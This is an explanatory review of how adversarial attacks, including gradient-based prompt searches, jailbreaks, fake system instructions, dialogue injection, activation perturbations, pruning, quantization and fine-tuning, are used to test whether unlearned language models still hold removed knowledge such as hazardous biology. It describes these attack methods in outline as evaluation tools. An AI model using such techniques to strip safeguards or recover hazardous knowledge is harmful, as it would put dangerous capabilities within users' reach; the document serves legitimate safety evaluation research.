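# Fixed attack suites and tampering attacks as tests of what an unlearned language model still knows

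## Why attack a model to find out whether it has forgotten something?

Machine unlearning means trying to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without changing its other abilities. In a large language model, that knowledge is stored in the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and there is no single entry to delete. A company may want to unlearn because someone has demanded that it erase their personal data, because it trained the model on a book without a licence, or because the model can answer questions about pathogens that the company doesn't want it to answer. Retraining from scratch without the offending text would solve the problem, but this is usually too expensive for a large model, so most unlearning methods use a short period of extra training instead.

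The forget set is the data whose content the model should forget, and the retain set is the data whose content it should keep. The standard of success is a retain-only model, which developers would have got by training without the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define this standard formally in *Position*. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many slightly different models. Exact unlearning therefore requires the distribution of models after unlearning to equal the distribution that training on the retain set alone would produce. Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ by up to a fixed tolerance, measured on either the weights or the models' behaviour.

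Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for this and use other names for the rest. Common usage is looser. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), describes the aim as removing a target's influence while preserving other capabilities. That description also covers cases where nobody can list the documents the model's knowledge came from.

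Hardly anyone can compare an unlearned model with one trained only on the retained data. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that the training data of large models are often inaccessible, and that retraining would cost too much even if the data were available. Researchers instead test the unlearned model with questions about the forgotten material, where its score should fall, and questions about everything else, where its score should hold steady. Thaker and colleagues reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found this design in 82% of them.

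### Removed, or only hard to reach

When an unlearned model gets a question about the forget set wrong, the fact may be gone from the weights, or it may still be there but unlearning has blocked the route it used to take to the output.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a way to separate these cases in principle. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Their test can be pictured by adding a second world in which it was founded in 1949, all the training text gives that year, and the training and unlearning procedures are the same. If unlearning removed the fact, the final weights in the two worlds differ only through the ordinary randomness of training. The condition is I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, the amount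 that seeing one quantity reveals about another. If the value is above zero, the weights keep a trace of the fact, and someone may find a way to read it. The definition suits only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as the year in this example.

Nobody can build the second world for a real model, so this is a definition, not a test. Still, there are reasons to suspect that unlearning hides knowledge rather than removing it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU, a widely used unlearning method. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text pushes its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between reading a text and producing an answer, towards a random direction. The later layers can then extract little from them. The training changes only three layers, and Li and colleagues themselves say that RMU may obfuscate knowledge more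 than it unlearns it.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts a level between suppression and true forgetting, at which the knowledge is weaker but still present. It places most gradient-based methods at the lowest level, suppression, where the model stops giving the answer to ordinary prompts but still has the knowledge.

How much leftover knowledge matters depends on who has access to the model's weights. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and users can only send the model text, knowledge that no prompt can elicit does little harm. Once the weights are public, anyone can alter them to try to recover that knowledge. Li and colleagues assumed the first setting and excluded retraining by an attacker from their threat model, reasoning that a provider can always apply unlearning as the last step before serving the model.

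### Two benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from two sets of questions, which Thaker and colleagues found in 31% of the papers they surveyed.

WMDP-Bio is the biology part of the benchmark that Li and colleagues built as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. It has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology, viral vectors and the history of bioweapons. Experts wrote the questions to be closely related to dangerous knowledge without containing it. Scoring is automatic and takes whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable as its answer, so a model cannot avoid answering by refusing. Blind guessing scores about 25%. Li and colleagues used biology papers, including those the questions were based on, as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. Unlearning with RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% and the larger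 Yi-34B's from 75.3% to 30.7%.

WMDP-Bio is attractive because it tests real knowledge that the model picked up in the ordinary way, scattered through its original training. Li and colleagues held back 122 questions that they judged too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr-7B's accuracy on those was close to its accuracy on the public ones both before and after unlearning. So accuracy on the public questions does seem to track more dangerous knowledge. But the benchmark has no retain-only model. Nobody knows what Yi-34B would have scored had it never seen the material, and the 25% expected from random guessing is a poor estimate.

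*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing how a model that never learned hazardous biology would score on WMDP-Bio. It trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. The ordinary model scored 52.8%, and the two filtered ones scored 39.9% and 41.2%. Part of the gap between the filtered models' scores and the 25% expected from random guessing comes from the questions themselves, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models all picked the right answer to 405 questions when shown only the four options. On the remaining 868 questions, the filtered models scored about 34% and the ordinary one 43%. Filters let some relevant text through, and a different model would guess better or worse, so ignorant models would not all score 40%.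 But an unlearned model that scores 31% may well be doing worse than an ignorant one would, probably because unlearning has damaged its ability to guess along with its other abilities. In that case, a later rise to 40% might show only that its ability to guess had returned.

*TOFU* has the opposite strengths. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. They trained existing models on these pairs, which must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. No other text mentions these people, so the experimenters know exactly where the knowledge came from, and they can produce a retain-only model with another short training run on the remaining authors.

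Maini and colleagues compare the unlearned model directly with the retain-only model. For each question about a forgotten author, they compute each model's truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a reworded correct one, adjusted for length. They then compare the two sets of ratios with a statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) and call the p-value the "forget quality". A high value means that the test did not detect a difference between the models, which is weaker than showing that they are alike. Maini and colleagues note that a model reduced to gibberish can score well, so they also measure general usefulness.

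TOFU's weakness is that the model learns its facts late, in a brief round of training after pretraining. Deeb and Roger compared such facts with facts learned in pretraining, and their results suggest that tests on late-learned facts may overstate how well unlearning holds up. Success on TOFU is therefore doubtful evidence that a method can remove knowledge a model learned over months of pretraining.

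Passing either benchmark in its plain form shows only that the model doesn't reveal the information when asked directly. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) took models that had unlearned two of the TOFU authors, several with a forget quality above 0.91, and had a second language model rewrite the questions repeatedly until something leaked. Depending on the unlearning method, between 72.8% and 84.3% of the responses revealed part of the answer, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected model. The threshold for a leak was low (0.2 on an automatic judge's scale), and a human check of ten responses agreed with the judge on only seven. Some of the rewritten questions were also multiple-choice, so a model could answer them correctly by guessing. These weaknesses are unlikely to account for all of the contrast between the high leak rates and the near-perfect forget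 quality.

### Three kinds of attack

An attack here is any deliberate attempt to recover the forgotten material from the model. Carmen Montenegro, one of TOFU's invented authors, writes historical fiction. Suppose a model has unlearned Montenegro and some other authors, and now gives Montenegro's genre as romance.

An input-space attack changes only the text that goes into the model. The attacker might request a librarian's note on where to shelve Montenegro's novels, ask the question in French, or have a program search for a string of odd characters that gets the model to give the right answer. Anyone with access to a chat window can try this.

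A latent-space attack leaves the question as it is and changes the activations while the model runs. Here the attacker looks for a fixed set of numbers that, when added to the activations at some layer, makes the model answer correctly about the other forgotten authors. The attacker then adds the same numbers while asking about Montenegro. The layer can be the first one, where the model turns each word or piece of a word into numbers called an embedding. This attack requires access to the model's internals.

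Attacks on the weights change the model itself. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker briefly trains the model on the biographies of the other forgotten authors, leaving out Montenegro's, and then asks the question. If the model answers "historical fiction", it did not learn that from the new training text. One correct genre could be a lucky guess, so real tests score many questions. Pruning, which deletes some of the weights, and quantization, which stores them at lower precision, can also undo unlearning. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which reports eleven attacks against a range of unlearned models, uses "model tampering" to cover attacks on both activations and weights.

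### Counting what comes back

The simplest measure of recovery is the rise in the score, in percentage points. The other common measure is a share of what the unlearning had taken away:

recovery = (score after attack − unlearned score) / (original score − unlearned score)

Suppose a model scores 70% before unlearning, 30% after it, and 58% after an attack. Unlearning removed 40 points and the attack recovered 28, so the attack recovered 28/40, or 70%, of what unlearning had removed.

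It helps to look at both the recovered share and the scores behind it. If a weak unlearning method had lowered the score only from 70% to 66%, and an attack raised it to 69%, the share would be 75%, but the gain would be only three points, which a handful of questions could produce. The share can also mislead when the unlearned model scores below what a truly ignorant model would. If a truly ignorant model would have scored 40% in the first example, an attack that lifts the unlearned model from 30% to 40% counts as a recovery of 25% even though it has restored no facts. The share can exceed 100% if the attacked model ends up better than the original, which is a sign that the attack has added new knowledge.

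Other ratios have similar names. Deeb and Roger's "recovery rate" divides the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, without subtracting anything. If the original model in the invented example reached 72% after retraining, the recovery rate would be 58/72, or 81%, whereas the formula above gives 70%. A model that had forgotten everything and scored 25% by guessing would still have a recovery rate of 35%. Their main result, that retraining recovers at least 88% of the accuracy on facts from pretraining, uses this ratio.

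### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack shows that the model still had the knowledge, provided the attack itself did not supply the answers. Failure is much harder to interpret. The worst case is the highest score that any attack of a given kind could reach. An evaluator tries some of those attacks and records the best result, which is a lower bound on the worst case and may fall short of it by any amount. More searching can raise the bound, but the evaluator cannot tell from the search how far below the worst case it remains.

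Input-space attacks cannot test every possible input because there are far too many. Che and colleagues observe that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power of 100 such strings. Any attack can try only a tiny fraction of them, and clever search methods only choose which ones to try.

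Early tests of RMU missed knowledge that was still in the weights. Li and colleagues attacked their own unlearned model with an automatic search for adversarial strings. On the original Yi-34B, the search extracted the answers to two test prompts in fewer than 50 steps. On the unlearned version, it was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the right answers off the activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues took both results as signs of robustness, which was reasonable given their evidence. But later in 2024, Deeb and Roger reported that other researchers had broken RMU with prompts written by hand, and their own retraining returned its accuracy to near the original level.

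An evaluator who has to decide whether to release a model needs a figure that errs toward overestimating what the model still knows. Engineers take a similar approach when they test a structure under loads heavier than any it should meet in use. Che and colleagues propose tampering attacks on the same reasoning, since someone who can change a model's weights has far more power over it than someone who can only prompt it. If such an attack reliably recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt anyone will ever find, a low score after it would be real evidence of forgetting.

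## Which attacks have been put into standard suites, and how do they work?

Until 2024, researchers who proposed an unlearning method rarely attacked it. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) reviewed 17 earlier works. Four put related text in the prompt to draw out the forgotten material, and one retrained the model. None asked questions in another language or used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its restrictions.

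Lynch and colleagues then ran eight tests on a single model. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had made it in 2023 by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget Harry Potter, using text in which generic words replaced the books' names and terms. They had GPT-4 grade how well the model continued passages about Harry Potter and called the grade "familiarity", which unlearning had cut by 77%.

Four of the eight tests were attacks. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian recovered little, but this was a weak test because the original model also did badly in those languages. Two jailbreak prompts raised familiarity modestly. Familiarity also rose when the prompt included the opening lines of the first book or a summary. The last attack was fine-tuning on either 800 sentences from the first three books (about 1% of the whole series) or 8,000 (about 10%). After the larger run, the unlearned model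 came close to the original model's familiarity before any fine-tuning. Text from the books can also teach a model about Harry Potter, so Lynch and colleagues gave the original model the same training, and it remained more familiar with the series than the unlearned model.

The most damaging result came from asking different questions, without any attack. The unlearned model did about as well as the original on Harry Potter trivia and better on short-answer questions. Familiarity scores are higher for text full of Harry Potter terms, which the unlearning had trained the model to avoid. Linear probes also recovered the answers to easy questions equally well from both models' activations. One of the last two tests compared unlearning with instructing the original model to feign ignorance, and the other checked for damage to neighbouring subjects such as English mythology.

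### Searching for a prompt

Che and colleagues built a larger suite in 2025, with five input-space attacks and six tampering attacks. They ran it on 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored the results on WMDP-Bio. Except for fine-tuning, each attack could use 64 questions from the benchmark and had to produce one string or perturbation that would be applied to every question. Otherwise, an attacker could tailor a string to each question to make the model answer "B", which would not show what the model knows.

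Two of the input-space attacks, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and AutoPrompt, search for prompts using gradients. A gradient gives, for each number in a calculation, the direction in which a small change would make a chosen output more probable. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but these attacks keep the weights fixed and adjust the prompt. The program starts with an arbitrary string, uses the gradient to estimate which token swaps would make the right answers more probable, tests many of them, keeps the best and repeats. It tests the swaps because replacing a token is a large change, and estimates from a gradient can be wrong for anything but small changes. The search needs access to the weights, but anyone who can prompt the model can use the string it finds.

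BEAST, the third attack, needs no gradients. It builds a string one token at a time from continuations to which the model assigns high probability, keeping several candidates at each step. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, guides the search. Che and colleagues put the string between the question and the answer options. If they had put it after the options, the search could have added hints about the options to the string.

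The fourth attack, PAIR, uses another language model to search for prompts. The attacking model writes a prompt, receives the result, and writes a better one. The original version writes a new prompt for each request, but Che and colleagues had it write a single ending to add to every question. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, also tried PAIR but dropped it because the text it wrote often contained clues or partial answers. When a prompt injects information in this way, a correct answer may show only that the attacking model supplied it.

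For the fifth attack, Che and colleagues used some trial and error to write a sentence that presents the questions as part of an answer key that experts have checked. They also tried translation and prompts with many examples, but left both out because they consistently failed. Leaving them out saves computing time, but the failures were all on versions of one model, and an attack that fails against current unlearning methods might work against a later one.

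### Changing activations and weights

Activations are continuous, so an attack can follow the gradient directly instead of jumping from token to token. Che and colleagues use two such attacks, both on a fixed sentence that introduces the biology questions. One adds a perturbation to the sentence's embeddings, and the other adds one to its activations at layer 5. The perturbation need not correspond to any words a user could type, but Che and colleagues cap its size, which keeps the model closer to its normal operation.

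Their pruning attack multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the signals that reach it and deletes the 15% of weights with the lowest products, which seem to matter least. Pruning gives the model no biology text to learn from, so if the score rises, unlearning probably depended on a delicate adjustment that the deletions disrupted.

This suite does not include quantization, though other test collections do. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small set of values, and a model stored with 4 bits per weight has only 16 of them for each group of weights. Suppose a weight was 0.31 before unlearning and 0.28 after, and the nearest available values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Both round to 0.3, which erases the change unlearning made. Unlearning methods that make many small changes are therefore more vulnerable than methods that make large ones. People often quantize models to save memory,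 so they could undo unlearning without meaning to.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is one of the model's weight matrices, and B and A are two narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as W. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. With the width of 16 that Che and colleagues use, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. LoRA therefore needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, and it can also reach different results because the correction is limited.

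The suite has nine fine-tuning settings. Eight train on biology papers from either the forget set or the retain set of WMDP-Bio, four with full fine-tuning and four with LoRA. The ninth uses LoRA on Wikipedia text. According to the main text, every run uses at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but the appendix lists several runs of 25 or 50 steps on 400 examples. Even 50 steps takes little computation compared with GCG, a prompt search that used between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes (runs of the model on an input). Each latent-space attack used 600 forward passes and 600 gradient calculations.

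Fine-tuning on biology papers may teach the model some of the answers. Benign fine-tuning largely avoids this by training on text unrelated to the forgotten topic. It can still bring knowledge back, since any training changes the weights and may disrupt whatever was blocking the answer. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) tested two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, and found that retraining on benign data restored the harmful capabilities.

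A suite needs to include fine-tuning on both the forgotten topic and other topics, because unlearning methods differ in which they withstand, and testing with only one could misrank them. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared the two, and also tested quantization and jailbreaks. Methods that train the model's outputs away from the forget set generally held up better when the new text was on the forgotten topic, while methods that scramble the activations, such as RMU, held up better when it was on something else.

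### Measuring during the attack

A single score at the end of a fine-tuning run gives no idea of how long the model held out. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, run four full fine-tuning attacks with fixed settings for 500 steps each and test the model every 100 steps. At each test they multiply two numbers. Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. They call the area under the resulting curve the tamper resistance integral:

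TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt

Here t is the training step and T is the last step. The published values range from 0.145 to 0.358, so Dahlgren and Muhamed evidently divide by the length of the run, which makes the TRI an average of the product.

Two hypothetical models might both start at 0.5 and end at 0.2. One stays at 0.5 until step 400 and then falls, while the other has already fallen to 0.2 by step 100. Joining the measurements with straight lines gives averages of 0.47 for the first and 0.23 for the second. Testing only at the end would give them equal scores, although the first model takes an attacker far more training. Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that some models got worse and then partly recovered during the attack, so the final measurement can miss the worst point.

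However, the measurements are too far apart for much of today's unlearning. Che and colleagues undid most of the methods they tested within 16 steps, long before step 100. Each benchmark also has only 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, and small differences in the ranking are unreliable. A version of Llama 3 8B hardened against perturbations of its activations scored 0.321, and the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. This gap is too small to support Dahlgren and Muhamed's view that the defence succeeded.

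The TRI also doesn't distinguish resistance to attacks from ignorance. Eight of the eleven models in the comparison are ordinary released models that nobody had unlearned or hardened, and one that knew little biology to begin with gets a good safety score without resisting anything. The most extreme case is a version of Llama 3 8B defended with TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Its average safety was 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8% of four-option questions correctly, when blind guessing would get 25%. It probably failed to give a usable answer most of the time. Because the TRI multiplies safety by capability, the model still came last, with a score of 0.145 (0.161 in the paper's text).

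### Searching for the strongest settings

Fixed settings make a suite easy to repeat and reduce the compute it needs, but they can suit one model and not another. If the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, is too low, the attack barely changes the model. If it is too high, the attack badly damages the model, and the resulting low score looks like resistance. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running each attack 40 times on each model, with a program that searches for better settings. It then selects the trial that produced the most harmful model, considering only trials in which the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by at most 10% of its original value. A model that starts at 45% may therefore fall to 40.5%.

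They tested 21 open-weight models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, against nine attacks. Eight of the attacks are forms of fine-tuning:

- full and LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples
- full and LoRA fine-tuning on harmless ones
- fine-tuning on harmful examples in other languages
- three kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", which builds a jailbreak trick into the training examples

The ninth attack perturbs the embeddings. StrongREJECT measures harm by scoring, from 0 to 1, how fully, specifically and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. Every model scored above 0.74 under its most damaging attack. One form of jailbreak-tuning did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84, while plain full fine-tuning averaged 0.82. The embedding attack was comparatively mild on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

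These scores measure lost refusals. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon usually still has the knowledge, and the attack only has to stop it from refusing. The scores therefore don't show whether an attack can bring back knowledge that unlearning has removed. A high StrongREJECT score doesn't show that the answers are correct, either. Hossain and colleagues note that their toolkit could also test safeguards that rely on the model lacking the knowledge, but did not study any. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before any attack.

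The procedure is still useful for testing unlearning. The limit on lost ability matters because a search that only maximizes the harmfulness score can choose a broken model. Without the limit, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, and a model that weak is unlikely to be much help to anyone planning harm.

Anyone applying the same search to unlearned knowledge would have to allow for luck. A model that guesses blindly on all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions scores about 25%, with a standard error of 1.2 points. If it guessed afresh in each of 40 trials, the best trial would score nearly 28% on average. Choosing the settings on half of the questions and scoring the model on the other half would remove this upward bias.

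### Suites that use only prompts

Gupta and colleagues, at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, attacked their unlearned TOFU models with 40 questions and eight styles of prompt, which they call suites:

- role play
- an appeal to authority, such as academic research
- fake system instructions
- a direct request
- a hypothetical scenario
- multiple choice
- a structured, step-by-step format
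- a text for the model to complete

With one result for each question in each style, that made 320 for each of four unlearning methods.

The judge model's overall leak rates were 72.8% to 84.3%, but they differed widely by attack style. Appeals to authority and fake system instructions worked best, at 82.5% to 90%, and multiple choice worked worst, at 45% to 70%. Surprisingly, direct requests, which do little more than ask for the full factual answer, still succeeded in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases. Either these models reveal secret information under hardly any pressure, or the judge counts a good deal of non-secret information as leaks.

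The human check of ten responses gives some reason to doubt the judge. Two of the three disagreements were wrong guesses that the judge had counted as leaks. In one, the model answered that an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist. The right answer was a florist and a game developer, but the judge scored the response 0.739, far above the threshold of 0.2. The third disagreement was a real leak that scored 0.190, just below the threshold. Ten hand-picked cases cannot give an error rate, but the attacker tries again whenever the judge finds no leak, so a lenient judge has several chances to count a wrong guess as one.

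Gupta and colleagues also defend the judge by noting that its scores correlate strongly (r = 0.924) with the overlap in wording between the response and the right answer. This doesn't prove the judge is accurate, because a wrong answer about the parents' jobs can repeat most of the words in the right one.

Running the same attacks on a retain-only model would give a baseline, because any leaks the judge found in its responses would be lucky guesses or the judge's mistakes. Gupta and colleagues had such a model but report no attack results for it. The best unlearning method scored 72.8%, which would be close to true ignorance if the retain-only model had scored 70%, but would mean the methods had removed very little if it had scored 10%.

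In a separate test, they translated the questions into seven languages, without any adversarial wording. Only 33 of 1,116 responses, about 3%, overlapped enough with the right answer to count as leaks. They measured these leaks differently, so the figure isn't comparable with the ones above, but translation also worked poorly as an attack in the other two suites that tried it. As with Harry Potter, the low rate may partly reflect how poorly the model answers in those languages.

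Diamant and colleagues use the multiple-choice questions of WMDP, so they don't need a judge. Their suite, WMDP++, puts related passages or solved questions before the test question. It also uses GCG and two conversational attacks. Crescendo works towards its aim over several turns, and dialogue injection inserts an invented earlier conversation. The suite's score is the highest accuracy that any attack reaches.

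Before the attacks, two unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B scored almost the same on the biology questions, with 25.0% for the one unlearned with RMU and 26.1% for the one unlearned with another method, SimNPO. The best attack raised the RMU model's score to 28.1% and the SimNPO model's to 60.1%. The prompts clearly exposed knowledge that SimNPO had left in the model, and Diamant and colleagues conclude that RMU erases knowledge far more robustly. However, part of this robustness comes from damage to the model's other abilities. RMU also cut the Llama model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 60% to 40%, and its accuracy on 100 harmless questions close to the forbidden topic from 100% to 26%.

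RMU did less damage to the general knowledge of another model, Zephyr-7B, where the best attack reached only 36.4%. This is still weak evidence of erasure, because Deeb and Roger found that retraining worked well against RMU.

The results for Zephyr-7B also show a flaw in the scoring. The version unlearned with SimNPO scored 45.6% on the plain questions and 41.4% under the best attack. Adversarial text can lower a model's score as well as raise it, so an evaluator who picks the highest score should count the plain questions as one of the attempts.

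### Attacks built into general toolkits

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) collects benchmarks, unlearning methods and metrics for text models in one repository and compares eight methods on ten metrics. It also uses relearning and quantization to test the metrics. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach, quantizing or retraining models that score as successfully unlearned on a metric. If the forgotten facts return after quantization, which only rounds the weights, the model's passing score was wrong.

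*Open-MMUnlearning* is for models that take images as well as text. It includes relearning, 4-bit quantization, linear probes and text jailbreaks, along with image-specific attacks. One replaces a picture with another that has the same relevant content, a second writes the request inside an image, and a third slightly alters the pixels. The toolkit also has five membership tests, which do not recover an answer but use a model's output probabilities or gradients to estimate whether it was trained on a particular example.

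Chen and colleagues set stricter rules for their attacks than the text suites do. The relearning data may not contain the questions used for scoring. A retain-only model gets the same training, and the attack counts as evidence of leftover knowledge only if the unlearned model recovers faster. They also report the change on retained material, to check whether the attack made the model better or worse at everything.

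Their summary score averages the results of attacks on the model, attacks on the input and membership tests into a "robustness" figure between 0 and 1. A model trained on all the data, with no unlearning, scored 0.759, and the retain-only model scored 0.776. On the membership tests alone, the model with the knowledge scored slightly better than the one without it. The highest robustness score, 0.881, went to an unlearned model that had lost most of its general usefulness. Because the summary score barely separates a model with all the knowledge from one without it, it cannot show how much an unlearned model has forgotten. Only the separate attack results, compared with the retain-only model's, are useful for that.

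The table compares the main suites. "Searched" means that a program looks for the strongest version of an attack.

| Suite | Attacks | What it scores | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynch and colleagues | Translation, jailbreaks, related text in the prompt, fine-tuning | Familiarity with Harry Potter | Fixed |
| Che and colleagues | Prompt search, hand-written prompt, embedding and latent perturbations, pruning, LoRA and full fine-tuning, benign fine-tuning | WMDP-Bio accuracy | Most prompts and all perturbations searched; pruning and fine-tuning fixed |
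| *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed) | Full fine-tuning | WMDP-Bio errors multiplied by general ability, every 100 steps | Fixed |
| *TamperBench* (Hossain and colleagues) | Harmful and benign fine-tuning, jailbreak-tuning, embedding perturbations | Compliance with harmful requests | Searched, 40 trials per attack and model |
| Gupta and colleagues | Eight styles of prompt; translation as a separate test | Leaks of TOFU answers, according to a judge model | Prompts searched |
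| WMDP++ (Diamant and colleagues) | Related text in the prompt, GCG, conversational attacks | Highest WMDP accuracy under attack | Related text fixed; other prompts searched |
| *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen and colleagues) | Relearning, quantization, text and image attacks; probes and membership tests as further checks | Recovered answers and traces of training data | Budgets fixed in advance; some attacks searched |

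No suite in the table both searches for the best fine-tuning settings and scores unlearned knowledge. Dahlgren and Muhamed varied their settings and found that the TRI changed little, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, when a fixed fine-tuning run fails to recover the unlearned knowledge, a different learning rate or a few more steps might have succeeded.

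## What would it mean for a tampering attack to be an upper bound?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that fine-tuning attacks "establish an upper bound on the success rate of other adversarial evaluations". They cite Che and colleagues, who more cautiously report that, in their experiments, fine-tuning gave "conservative estimates" of how well input-space attacks would do. "Upper bound" can mean at least three different things here, and some notation helps distinguish them.

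Let R(a, M) be the recovery, in percentage points, when attack a is run on model M. For a set of attacks S, let R* be the recovery of the best attack in the set:

R*(S, M) = max R(a, M) over all attacks a in S

Suppose an evaluator runs eleven attacks on a model and the best one recovers 31 points. The set of all possible attacks includes those eleven, so its maximum is at least 31, but a twelfth attack might recover 45. If A is the set of all attacks and the suite S is a part of it, then

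R*(S, M) ≤ R*(A, M)

The inequality holds for fine-tuning attacks as well as prompts. Hossain and colleagues call the highest score among their nine attacks the "worst case", but the scores rose when they let the attacked models lose up to 20% of their general ability instead of 10%, with particularly large jumps for two of the smaller models. To call a suite's maximum an upper bound, an evaluator must also assume that the attacks in the suite are at least as strong as those outside it.

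"Upper bound" can also be used in the opposite sense. *Gone but Not Forgotten*, by Grimes, Abidi and colleagues, describes attacks on unlearned image models as giving an "empirical upper bound on privacy", which is a lower bound on leakage. This bound needs no further premise, because a model leaks at least as much as an attack extracts from it.

### Three claims with one name

Let F be the fine-tuning attacks that the evaluator actually runs. The three claims are:

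- Fine-tuning recovers at least as much from this model as any prompt or latent-space attack: R*(F, M) ≥ R*(P, M), where P is the set of those attacks.
- Fine-tuning recovers at least as much as the model truly retained: R*(F, M) ≥ K(M), where K(M) is the number of points that the knowledge left in the weights could add to the score.
- Fine-tuning today recovers at least as much as future attackers will: R*(F, M) ≥ R*(N, M), where N is the set of attacks that they will be able to run.

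An evaluator can compare a tampering attack only with prompts that someone has tried. When Che and colleagues made this comparison, fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt on nearly all of their models. They also used their existing input-space attacks as stand-ins for attacks that nobody has invented yet, which works if future attacks resemble current ones. But the success rates of their input-space attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with each other, so five such attacks provide much less variety than five unrelated ones would. Che and colleagues warn that real unforeseen attacks may be less alike.

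The claim about retained knowledge is harder to check because nobody can measure K(M) directly. It can also be true only because the attack taught the model something new. Suppose a model retained 20 points' worth of knowledge. Fine-tuning recovers 12 of those points and adds another 10 by teaching the model new information. The measured recovery is 22 points, which exceeds 20, even though the attack missed 8 points of retained knowledge. Feng and colleagues' main objection to fine-tuning tests is this information injection.

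If attacks could only recover what a model retained, and never taught it anything, fine-tuning that recovered all of it would recover at least as much as any prompt or future attack. But fine-tuning could recover at least as much as any of these without recovering everything. For example, fine-tuning might recover 20 points and the best prompt 12 from a model that retained 35.

### The argument from greater access

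The main argument for expecting fine-tuning to do better than prompting is that someone with the weights can do everything a prompter can, since they can leave the weights unchanged and type the prompt. If W is the set of everything that a person with the weights can do, it contains P, so we know without any experiment that R*(W, M) ≥ R*(P, M).

*Learning without training* (2025) shows that a prompt has the same effect on a block of a transformer, the standard design for language models, as a small change to the block's weights. The change to each weight matrix has rank one, the lowest rank a LoRA correction can have, though some blocks also need an added vector. The change is calculated for a particular token in a particular context, so the result doesn't show that one fixed set of altered weights could replace the prompt for every question.

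Changing the weights can also achieve things that prompting cannot. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt as evidence that a model uses to work out which of the tasks covered by its training it faces. On this view, a model can reach the best performance on some tasks only through further training, whatever the prompt. An attacker can therefore reach a larger set of models by changing weights than by prompting.

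However, evaluators don't measure R*(W, M). They run F, a few short training runs followed by plain questions. Both F and P are parts of W, but P is not part of F, so we can't tell from the argument from access which of the two recovers more.

A fine-tuning run starts from the unlearned weights and takes small steps that make some chosen text more probable. Weights that would answer the forgotten questions may exist nearby without the run ever reaching them. The result also depends on which text is chosen. Che and colleagues' fine-tuning did not target the right answers to benchmark questions. Their gradient-based prompt searches did, although they had less power over the model.

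Researchers who attack image classifiers met the same problem years earlier. A white-box attacker can see the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and look at the results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that white-box attacks should do better, since a white-box attacker has all the access a black-box attacker has and more. Yet black-box attacks often do better when a defence makes the gradients useless. The paper treats such a result as a sign that the white-box search failed, not that the defence is strong.

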